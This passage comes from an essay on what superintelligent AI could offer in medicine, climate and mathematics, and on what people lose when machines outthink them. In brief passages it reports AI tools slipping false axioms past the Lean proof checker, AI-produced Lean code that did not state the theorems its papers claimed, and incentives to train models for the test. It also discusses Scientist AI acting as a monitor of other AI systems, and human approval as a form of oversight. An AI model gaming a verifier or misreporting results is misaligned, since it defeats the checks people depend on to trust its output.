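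Supporters of more general machines can fairly point to this weakness. Choosing a target well requires combining genetics, cell biology, old trial results and doctors' experience, and a machine that had mastered all of them might notice what each specialist missed. But sometimes nobody has recorded the necessary fact. If no one has measured what happens in the brain twenty years before Alzheimer's symptoms appear, even a superintelligence would have to wait for someone to measure it. How far better thinking could raise the success rate therefore depends on what share of failures come from overlooking known facts rather than from facts nobody has yet discovered, and no one knows that share.

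### Climate

People lack some of the inventions they need to limit climate change and fail to use others that they have. Cement production is an example of the first problem. Manufacturers heat limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide as it breaks down, so a cement works would emit the gas even if it ran entirely on solar power. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that technologies not yet on the market would provide about 35 per cent of the cuts needed to reach net zero emissions by 2050, down from almost half in its 2021 estimate.

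The other 65 per cent would come from technologies that people can already buy. At the end of 2023, projects with a capacity of about 2,600 gigawatts were waiting to connect to American electricity grids, roughly twice the capacity of all the country's power stations. Most of the projects were solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Many would never have gone ahead anyway, but a lack of technical knowledge was not what caused the queue.

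Suppose a country could eliminate 65 of every 100 tonnes of its emissions with existing technology, but politics and slow permits limit it to using half of the technology it has. Its emissions fall by 32.5 tonnes. If a superintelligence supplied every missing invention and the country still used only half of its technology, they would fall by 50 tonnes. Fully using existing technology would cut them by 65 tonnes without any new inventions. Eliminating all 100 tonnes would require both the new inventions and full use of the technology.

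The two problems are connected because adopting something cheap takes less political will. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because households and factories wanted to escape high electricity bills. If a machine found a cheaper way to make clean steel, steelmakers might switch to it even though years of climate negotiations had not persuaded them to.

Carbon removal is different, since whoever pays for it gets only a tiny share of the benefit. If removal cost $100 a tonne, offsetting each year's roughly 38 billion tonnes of fossil fuel emissions would cost $3.8 trillion. An invention might reduce the price to $30, but governments would still have to agree on who should pay more than a trillion dollars a year.

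A superintelligence might also help with the politics by predicting the effects of policies or drafting a fair treaty. But governments could ignore its advice, as they have often ignored scientists. A machine that could force them to follow it would have the kind of power over people that opponents of superintelligence fear most.

In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world would not meet its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. The forthcoming chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* argues against such bets. It concedes that a machine with every possible intellectual ability might solve any problem that has a solution. But nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it might need so much computing time that its answer would come too late for the climate. A machine that could help within a few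 decades would have to be more limited, and good at picking out the information that matters to a human problem. According to the chapter, enthusiasts seldom explain which abilities such a machine would need or how it would use them.

Its doubts about today's technology have looked weaker since general-purpose models solved famous problems in mathematics in 2026. Its complaint about missing explanations is still fair. Amodei gave a detailed explanation for biology, but nobody has given an equally detailed one for climate, where much depends on things other than thinking.

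### Tools without the rival

Some researchers want to design machines that deliver most of the benefits without becoming rivals to people. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without supervision). AlphaFold is highly intelligent in a narrow field, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre would let companies build "Tool AI" with one or two of these properties, but not machines that are strong in all three.

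To enforce this, he wants governments to limit computing power. No company could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Governments would have to revise the limits regularly, because programmers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. Anyone who built a machine that combined the three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm it did.

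Yoshua Bengio would restrict autonomy much more than intelligence. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data and estimate how probable each one is. The other would use all the theories to answer questions. People could ask the system which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations of a disease, then decide whether to run it.

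They could also use it to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose another AI wants to release a new microbe to break down plastic. Scientist AI gives 90 per cent probability to a theory on which the chance of serious harm is 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent probability to a theory on which it is 20 per cent. The overall chance of harm is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 per cent. If people had set a limit of 1 per cent, Scientist AI would block the release, even though the more probable theory makes it look safe. A machine that relied only on its favourite theory would have allowed it.

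Bengio's proposal still involves machines that outthink people. Scientist AI could understand biology far better than any biologist, as its designers hope it will. It would satisfy most people who want a superior machine only for cures, but it might disappoint those who hold the successor view, because they want an heir with goals of its own and Scientist AI would only answer questions.

### The case for general, independent machines

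A common reply is that these proposals remove what makes AI useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents, systems that act on their own to achieve a goal, tend to outcompete tools because they can also choose what to look at, what to calculate and what to try next. MAI-DxO's results partly support this. Much of its success came from choosing what to ask, and it would probably have missed the hand sanitiser if it could only have commented on tests that someone else had ordered.

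Autonomy is also easy to add. If a system can answer any question well, a programmer can write a short program that repeatedly asks it "What should I do next to achieve this goal?" and carries out the answer. The result is an agent, even if the system's designers didn't intend to build one. So Bengio's plan would need rules about how people use Scientist AI as well as a careful design.

But a system can choose the next step without being free to take it. MAI-DxO could suggest the question about hand sanitiser and a doctor could ask it. Keeping a person in charge takes time, but the delay matters less when the work is already slow. If an experiment on mice takes 30 days and a biologist takes a day to approve it, the research takes about 3 per cent longer. If a test of a computer program takes one minute and a person takes a day to approve it, the work takes more than 1,400 times as long. Human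 supervision would therefore add relatively little delay in medicine, where slow trials already limit what a superintelligence could do. The companies lose most from supervision when they use AI to build better AI, which is also where opponents of superintelligence most want people to stay in charge.

Some experts expect AI to speed up science greatly without ever transforming civilisation, a view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the replacement doctrine. If they are right, people can have many of the benefits without having to decide whether to build a superintelligence. If a superintelligence is possible, safer tools still lower the risk people should accept to get one. Maya, who had 40 years left and could gain 40 more from cures, would have been better off building a superintelligence than never building one if the risk of death was below 50 per cent. If safer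 tools would eventually give her 30 of those extra years, she could expect 70 years without a superintelligence and 80(1 − *p*) with one, where *p* is the risk of death. Building it would then be better for her only if the risk were below 12.5 per cent.

If the tools gave her only five of the 40 years, the limit would be about 44 per cent. The lower limit seems more realistic for diseases like pulmonary fibrosis, where specialised systems have already found a promising drug and most of the remaining delay is in the trials. The higher limit may be more realistic for Alzheimer's, where researchers are still unsure what a drug should target.

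## Whether a discovery no one understands is worth having: mathematics in 2026

Aspirin helped patients for more than seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. It is harder to say who benefits from a theorem that nobody understands. In 2026, AI systems proved a great many theorems that almost nobody understood when they appeared.

In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points that are one unit apart. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October it released 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, by the count in DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in mathematics.

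The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. Primes thin out as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any limit. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is always close. Below a trillion, for example, the formula gives about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263. People had counted the primes that far long before 2026, but the proof covers every limit.

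Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. He published no ordinary paper with it, and said at first that one would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

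### What a formal proof certifies

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean users took about a day to check Alpöge's proof, and in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they certified four things:

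1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The 17 million lines compile without errors.
3. They prove exactly that statement and not a similar one.
4. Several checking programs accept every step.

A computer cannot confirm that a mathematical statement has been translated correctly into Lean, because only people know what they meant. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translator can turn a hard statement into an easy one. The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this kind of error, since experts had already examined its statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

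OpenAI's October papers need more caution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, mentions that three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. In a passage from the same post, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard estimates that for 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never said otherwise.

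The fourth point raises an old worry that the proof checker itself may be unreliable. DeMillo and Lipton, two computer scientists who have argued since 1979 that proofs need human readers, note that in 2026 AI tools found ways to get false axioms past Lean. Lean accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and at least one independent checker also missed the fault. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes his remedy, a checker called con-leche that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The Riemann proof passed con-leche and several other checkers.

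Software that checks formal proofs could itself be wrong, but human referees leave far more room for doubt. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led the team that finished a formal proof in 2014.

None of this checking requires anyone to see *why* a theorem is true. A much easier theorem, for example, is that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. One way to prove it is to try each possible remainder when *n* is divided by 6, which are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the remainder is 2, then *n*³ − *n* leaves the same remainder when divided by 6 as 2³ − 2, which is 6, so it is divisible by 6. The other five cases also work, but the result still looks like a coincidence.

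A mathematician could instead notice that *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), the product of three consecutive numbers. One of them must be a multiple of 3 and at least one must be even, so the product is a multiple of 6. Lean would accept either this proof or the earlier one, but anyone who follows this one can go on to work out that four consecutive numbers always multiply to a multiple of 24.

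### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In the past, mathematicians seldom had to choose between an answer and an explanation. To prove a hard theorem, they usually had to understand the subject better than anyone before them, so a proof was good evidence of new understanding. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how answers have increasingly come without explanations over the past fifty years. The first example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians proved it by reducing it to thousands of cases and having a computer check them. A more recent computer proof, about whole numbers that satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², takes up 200 terabytes.

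The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, values proofs both for their certainty and for helping people understand why a conclusion is true. It warns that automation could permanently destroy some of that understanding. Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected more sharply in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement that Tao (2026) published. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and fear that mass-producing answers about whether statements are true or false could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas.

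Terence Tao, who signed the statement, had explained the danger in a lecture that summer. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school can judge how well its pupils read by testing them on a hundred words. If the teachers drill those words, the scores go up but the reading does not improve. AI companies have a strong incentive to train for the test in the same way, because they use mathematics to train their models and impress investors.

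De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need proofs to be intelligible and shareable. The special merit of a proof, in their view, is that you can go through it yourself and need not take anyone's word for the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has its own difficulty with the case. Its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that it had not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

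The argument about trust is weaker than the argument about understanding. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own fields. Anyone with enough computing power can also recheck the Riemann proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he did so on his university's servers and all 175,187 files passed. But someone could check every line by hand, be quite certain that each one followed from the others, and still have no idea why the primes behave as they do.

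DeMillo and Lipton draw the harshest conclusion. They write that a verified proof nobody can read transmits a single bit of information, whether it was verified, and that its usefulness is "effectively zero" if a student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it. That conclusion does not follow from the claim that solving was a proxy for understanding. The smell of a ripe peach is a sign that it will taste good, but people also enjoy the smell. An answer might likewise be worth something even without understanding.

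### What a bare answer is worth

Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Now that the hypothesis is proved, those results hold unconditionally. For example, in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found 65 "convenient numbers", up to 1,848, that helped him identify large primes. Later mathematicians showed that his list is complete if a more general form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so there is no 66th convenient number. People can understand this fact without reading any Lean.

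DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature deleting "ifs", and that a result that depends on a conjecture is valid whether or not the conjecture is true. The conditional result about Euler's list was valid all along, but nobody knew until November that the list was complete.

An answer to a conjecture tells people more when they didn't expect it. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, and the same measure works for theorems. If mathematicians were 99 per cent sure of the Riemann hypothesis, learning that it is true would have a surprisal of less than 0.02 bits, far below DeMillo and Lipton's one bit. If they were 95 per cent sure that Erdős was right about unit distances, learning that he was wrong had a surprisal of about 4.3 bits. These percentages are invented, but the disproof did tell mathematicians more than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis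 would. A disproof also stops people from spending years trying to prove something false, and it often gives them an example to study.

The Association for Human Mathematics argues in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the hypothesis was valuable because it guided the development of large areas of mathematics. The new proof, it says, does not advance understanding in the same way, because proving something everyone already assumed gives much less guidance. That was a fair description of the proof on the day it appeared, but it could become less accurate if people find methods in the proof that they can use elsewhere.

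Some famous questions also have disappointing answers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution describes a fluid that, under an outside force designed for the purpose, reaches infinite speed, or some other physically impossible state, in a finite time. Klainerman, who studies equations of this kind, thinks we learn little about real fluids from it because the solution is contrived and probably unstable. Before computers could help, he would have called it "professional malpractice" to encourage someone to construct one by hand. He would much rather know whether fluids avoid such states from all but a few exceptional starting points, but neither people nor AI can yet prove that they do.

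### Digesting a proof afterwards

Tao does not expect mathematicians to learn much from a proof on the day it appears. He says a solution has to pass through a series of stages before it is fully useful to them. The Riemann proof passed through two of these stages quickly, and then progress slowed.

| Stage | What has to happen | The Riemann proof by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Someone finds a solution | Alpöge announced it on 20 November |
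| Verification | Others establish that it is correct | Lean users did so by the next day |
| Exposition | Someone writes an account that mathematicians can follow | A 265-page draft exists, with large gaps |
| Digestion | Mathematicians absorb the ideas into their own work | People are giving the first lectures |
| Canonicalisation | The result gets its best proof and a place in the textbooks | Not yet |

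Tao considers canonicalisation the slowest and most valuable stage, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results, and replace the first proof with the right one. He adds that AI systems also depend on this work, because they learn from theories people have spent centuries rebuilding.

Mathematicians could study the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before a computer certified it. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in the 1990s, and others soon wrote accounts of it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the formal proof, which an Anthropic model produced in September 2026, followed a 1995 exposition. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have a computer-certified proof but are still looking for an argument they can understand.

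They have made a quick start. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted the first version of his guide on 21 November and a longer one the next day. The guide reduces the hypothesis to a central inequality, and the inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, using Claude, posted a new version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. They also made an edition meant to be easier to follow, which is about four times as long as the compact one.

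Alpöge had predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, and admitted that much of the original was probably unnecessary. But people write long, forbidding proofs too. Klainerman and his colleagues needed well over two thousand pages to prove that certain black holes are stable, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof.

The greater difficulty is the number of proofs. Tao expects mathematics to move from an era of "proof scarcity" to one of "proof abundance", in which solutions pile up faster than anyone can explain them. If AI systems solved 400 major problems a year and mathematicians could digest 100, 1,500 solutions would be waiting after five years. If the systems were twice as fast over the same period, 3,500 would be waiting, and mathematicians would still have digested only 500.

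Nobody has to understand every proof, but it is hard to choose the best ones without knowing what is in them. Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain should be considered "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. The rule would make whoever ran the machine responsible for explaining the result. It would also have delayed the news about Euler's list, so a better version might let people announce a verified answer but give most of the credit to whoever explains it.

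In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about haste for a similar reason. They use and develop Lean, and they think a coordinated effort to put all of mathematics into formal language could help people explore the subject, but they expect lasting damage if people do it badly.

### Whether machines can explain

The backlog would matter less if AI could also do the explaining. Tao finds that its grammar is close to perfect, but it tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new and interesting ones. He also thinks a proof can be too smooth. When human authors have struggled with a step, they often leave an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covering it in frustrated notes, and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

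There are signs that AI can write clearer mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts graded the answers on correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an answer that needed at most minor revisions. Those models were public by the end of May, months before the Riemann proof. In October the blogger whom theHigherGeometer quotes complained that even experts found most of OpenAI's new papers hard to read. A colleague of his had got Claude to produce a better-written version of one, and he wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

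Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from three AI systems. For *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 build an interactive website that starts with a sum anyone can do by hand and includes a chapter on the proof. According to Anthropic, Claude found a smaller result in the same area of mathematics in August, volunteered to write a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

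Explaining what the hypothesis means is far easier than explaining why it is true, because people had already explained its meaning many times and AI could learn from them. Rubinstein's draft is the better test, and it is unfinished. But two weeks is a short time, since mathematicians normally take months just to decide whether a proof this important is correct.

### Whether AI invents ideas

Mathematicians often understand a subject better after someone invents a new concept, and Klainerman doubts that AI can invent one. His example is the search for a formula that solves equations containing *x*⁵, like the one schoolchildren learn for *x*². In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind exists. A few years later Évariste Galois showed that whether a particular equation can be solved by such a formula depends on the symmetries of its roots. Mathematicians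 have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra.

Klainerman thinks AI systems work best where people have already supplied the questions and concepts. But Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That may be a reason for Tsimerman to speak carefully, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

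The Riemann proof offers some evidence, because Alpöge described one of its main ideas in his announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One method, Sergei Stepanov's, is to find a polynomial that equals zero at every point you want to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros. If each point counts as a zero ten times, as *x* = 0 counts twice for *x*², there can be at most ten points.

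Mathematicians show that a polynomial's zero counts ten times by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Using ideas from a simpler problem, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* links to count primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one-line suggestion to astonish his colleagues.

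This is a real idea that one mathematician can explain to another, so it does not fit DeMillo and Lipton's picture of a maze of brute-force steps, and it makes Klainerman's doubt harder to maintain. But people devised both Stepanov's method and theta lifts. Alpöge does not credit Claude alone with the decision to chain the lifts, and he says he guided it to the right setting before it left him "in awe". Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) also traces the rival effort on Navier–Stokes, by Buckmaster and Alpöge, to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

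Helping to combine old tools in a startling way is more than Klainerman's account would suggest, but less than Tsimerman forecast. Nobody yet knows whether the chain of theta lifts will be more like Abel's proof or Galois's theory. Galois died in 1832, his main work did not appear in print until 1846, and mathematicians took decades more to absorb it.

### What people have learned from machines so far

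The clearest case of people gaining understanding from a machine's answer is a small one. Williamson and his colleagues studied a network made of every possible order of *n* books on a shelf, with a line between two orders if swapping two books turns one into the other. They wanted to find the largest hypercube in this network. A hypercube extends the square and the cube to any number of dimensions, and each extra dimension doubles the number of corners. With 50 books, you can easily find one with 25 dimensions by dividing the books into pairs and either swapping each pair or leaving it alone. A hypercube with more than 214 dimensions is impossible because it would have more corners than there are ways to order the books.

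Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve short programs, ran overnight and found a program that built far larger hypercubes than the team had seen. The program worked, but nobody knew why. The mathematicians spent several days "decompiling" it into something people could understand. The result was a natural construction whose number of dimensions grows like *n* log *n*, as fast as the upper limit does.

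People have also started to digest full proofs. In July OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that any network that can't be disconnected by cutting a single link has a collection of loops in which every link belongs to exactly two loops, just as every edge of a cube belongs to exactly two of its square faces. Williamson's references include an exposition of the proof that the mathematician Sang-il Oum published the same month. They also include remarks by nine mathematicians, among them Tsimerman, on the Erdős disproof, which appeared in May, the same month as the remarks. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of people crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December, eleven days after the Riemann announcement, to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

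These cases suggest that people can learn from a machine's discovery afterwards, and that such discoveries are not worthless. They also support the Fields medallists' view of where most of the value lies, because AlphaEvolve's program became mathematics that people could use elsewhere only once Williamson's team had worked out what it was doing. But the hypercubes were an easy case, since AlphaEvolve was searching for short programs, which are easier to understand than 17 million lines.

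The famous results also attracted unusual attention. If each of the 372 problems from October needed nine experts, as the Erdős disproof did, mathematicians would have to fill more than 3,300 places, and most would rather work on their own problems. As long as explanation is the slow step, proving theorems faster does little for anyone who wants to understand mathematics. If Altman is right that the world deserves to understand the universe, OpenAI would help more by explaining the proofs it has already released than by releasing hundreds more.

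## What people lose when machines think better than they do

People can learn from a machine's proof, but they can no longer be the ones who found it. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Some outsiders suspect that it matters very little and that the complaint is really about pride.

### Whether only pride is at stake

Turing thought that people who hoped machines could not think were protecting a flattering belief that humans are somehow superior to the rest of creation. He suggested they find consolation in the transmigration of souls. *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001) quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying he did not feel bad that machines already dig ditches better than people do and that cranes can lift more. Fredkin said that intellectuals now faced an "intellectual steam hammer", like the one John Henry raced in the American legend, but had no need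 to feel threatened. He found it "kind of far fetched" to think that we have to be the best in the universe.

Fredkin is right that few people need to be the best at anything. Nearly every mathematician knows someone who is better at mathematics, and most doctoral students chose to work under someone better than they were. Mathematicians were outdone by other people long before 2026, and that alone did not make them miserable.

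A brilliant colleague still leaves plenty for others to do. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, and its best mathematician could solve any of them in a month. She would solve 12 in a year, leaving 988 for others. If a machine were only as good as she is, its owner could run 1,000 copies and solve every problem within a month. Unlike her, the machine would take away other mathematicians' chance to do work that would otherwise go undone, and that loss could matter even to someone with no pride.

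### Why difficulty might be good

To judge that loss, we need to know why it would be good to do something difficult yourself when you could have the result anyway. Philosophers often start with games, because the result of a game is usually worth nothing. In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), Thomas Hurka builds on a definition by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought that playing a game has three elements:

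1. The player has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground.
2. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to reach it. Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
3. The player accepts these rules because they make the game possible.

Suits summarizes his definition of a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would gladly use one.

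Hurka argues that good games are worth playing partly because they are difficult. We count something as an achievement when it is hard to do, which is why starting a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale. He adds that it is good to love an activity for its difficulty, as amateur players do.

He offers a simple measure of achievement, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person reaches earns one point, plus one more for every other goal they reached on the way to it. If a mathematician proves a theorem from two lemmas, each of which depends on two smaller steps, the four steps earn one point each, the lemmas three each and the theorem seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected exercises would earn only seven points.

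This scoring helps show what a mathematician gives up by using AI. If AI does the four small steps, she earns one point for each lemma and three for the theorem, for a total of five. If it proves the lemmas too, she earns one point. But she could get back to 17 by attempting a bigger theorem, with seven parts of her own built on top of the machine's work. AI that does only the lower steps doesn't have to reduce anyone's achievements, as long as there are higher steps left for people to do.

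The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that leads to some product (Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*). The product need not be valuable. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement even though standing on top does nobody any good, but riding a helicopter to the top is not. In a later paper, *Failure*, she adds that flying a helicopter to the summit is so difficult that only one pilot had done it. The pilot achieved something, even though a passenger would not have. Someone who types a famous problem into an AI system and gets a proof back is more like the passenger.

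An achievement requires competence, which rules out flukes. If a man who has never played golf swings in the wrong direction, and a bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole, he has not achieved a hole in one. Bradford thinks difficulty is good because it exercises the will, which she regards as, like reason, a characteristic human capacity. One objection is that this would give us a reason to wash our clothes by hand in a basin. She answers that there are usually better achievements to pursue, and that plenty of people do bake bread or brew beer even when they could buy better.

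*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that she overemphasizes the will, and argues that an achievement can come from fully using any of several human capacities. This seems right for research, where a brilliant idea may take almost no effort. What people lose to AI therefore depends on which part of the work it takes over. They lose much of the effort but little of the insight if it does the long calculations and leaves the ideas to them, and the reverse if it has the ideas and leaves them to check the calculations.

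### The runner and the researcher

A runner loses nothing if a car is faster than she is. Cars aren't allowed in her race, and running to the finish line is just as hard for her if someone else drives across it.

Bradford's marathon example helps explain why. Frida wants to finish among the leading women, Georgia wants to be at least as fast as last year, and Henry, a beginner, wants to run the whole way without stopping to walk. If Georgia finishes 564th but a minute faster than last year, she has succeeded, whereas Frida would have failed if she finished there. Whether runners fail depends on their own goals, and none of them fails because a car could go faster.

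But a machine can thwart someone whose purpose is to find the first proof of a theorem, or a cure that patients need, by finding it before they do. Nobody else can then be the first to prove the theorem, and patients who already have a good cure don't need anyone to discover one.

On Bradford's account, a mathematician who finds her own proof after a machine has found one has still achieved something, just as people who climb Everest today do. Her work was as hard as if she had been first, and she did it as competently. She has lost only the chance to be first or to be needed. Hurka explains why that loss could matter. He imagines a world in which people can produce food and cure diseases by pushing a button. They could still go through the procedures of farming and medicine, but these would be games and would lack the extra value of feeding or curing anyone. For the same reason, he thinks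 we should admire Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, however hard it is to play chess as well as Kasparov.

A researcher who cares about patients should be delighted if a machine finds a cure first, and most researchers probably would be. They might also be sad that they weren't the ones to find it and that their years of work had made no difference. That sadness can sound selfish, but it is reasonable. The delight should still count for more, because it would be monstrous to hold back a cure so that a scientist could keep her purpose. But when a theorem has no known use, no patient suffers while mathematicians look for the proof. Their loss has to be weighed only against the value of knowing the answer sooner, and the loss might be greater.

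### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, apply this reasoning to paid work. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort and time it took them, and whether they did it voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three even when people keep their jobs. Some workers end up maintaining machines, like a band's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but do not play in it. Others follow instructions generated by a machine, like the Amazon warehouse workers who collect goods along a route that software has planned.

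People who direct machines keep more of the achievement, though perhaps less than it seems. Danaher and Nyholm point out that AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves and were as surprised by them as anyone. Alpöge had a larger part in the Riemann proof, but one of the most surprising suggestions came from Claude.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that the argument could mean either that automation removes some achievements or that it leaves people with fewer achievements overall. The first is plainly true, but judging the second requires counting new achievements too. The Riemann proof took a lifelong ambition away from many number theorists, but it also let one mathematician take part in something he might never have managed alone. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, made a rough count using Wikipedia's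 list of famous open problems. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, while in 2026 people claimed solutions to 13, all with AI. So more people may be able to take part in great discoveries, while fewer can make one alone.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several ways to make up for what workers lose. Employers could give them more independence, or let them add something personal to a machine's product, such as hand carving on factory furniture. Workers could take pride in what the whole team achieves. They could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family life. Danaher and Nyholm admit that this last option may not work if machines take over those activities too.

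### If nobody's effort were needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that people build a superintelligence safely, govern it well and share its benefits, and that human effort is then no longer necessary for any practical purpose. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality", and it goes much further than unemployment. People without jobs could still exercise to stay healthy, but even exercise would be unnecessary if tiny machines in the blood kept everyone fit.

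Suits thought that people in such a world would spend their time playing games, and that this would be the best possible life. Hurka agrees that it would be a good life but disagrees that games are better than everything else. Bostrom considers other sources of purpose. Arena Magazine's review, *A Solved World*, lists several of them, such as honouring the traditions of one's elders. Another is a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs you, personally, to do something. For example, a girl who wants her father to watch her school play would not be satisfied if a more attentive machine came instead.

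This is a good answer for purposes that depend on who does something, so friends and parents would keep a great deal. It helps a medical researcher less, because sick people want a cure and mostly do not care who finds it. A friend could ask her to look for a cure without machines, but if the machines already had one, her search would be a game in Suits's sense.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

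Chess has done well since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The website Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025, though many accounts are inactive and some people have several. The international federation's list of rated players has grown many times over since 1997, partly because the federation now accepts much weaker players. Much of the recent growth came from the pandemic, online streaming and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, so the figures are not evidence that computers made chess more popular. They do show that people will take up a game even when they have no hope of being the best at it.

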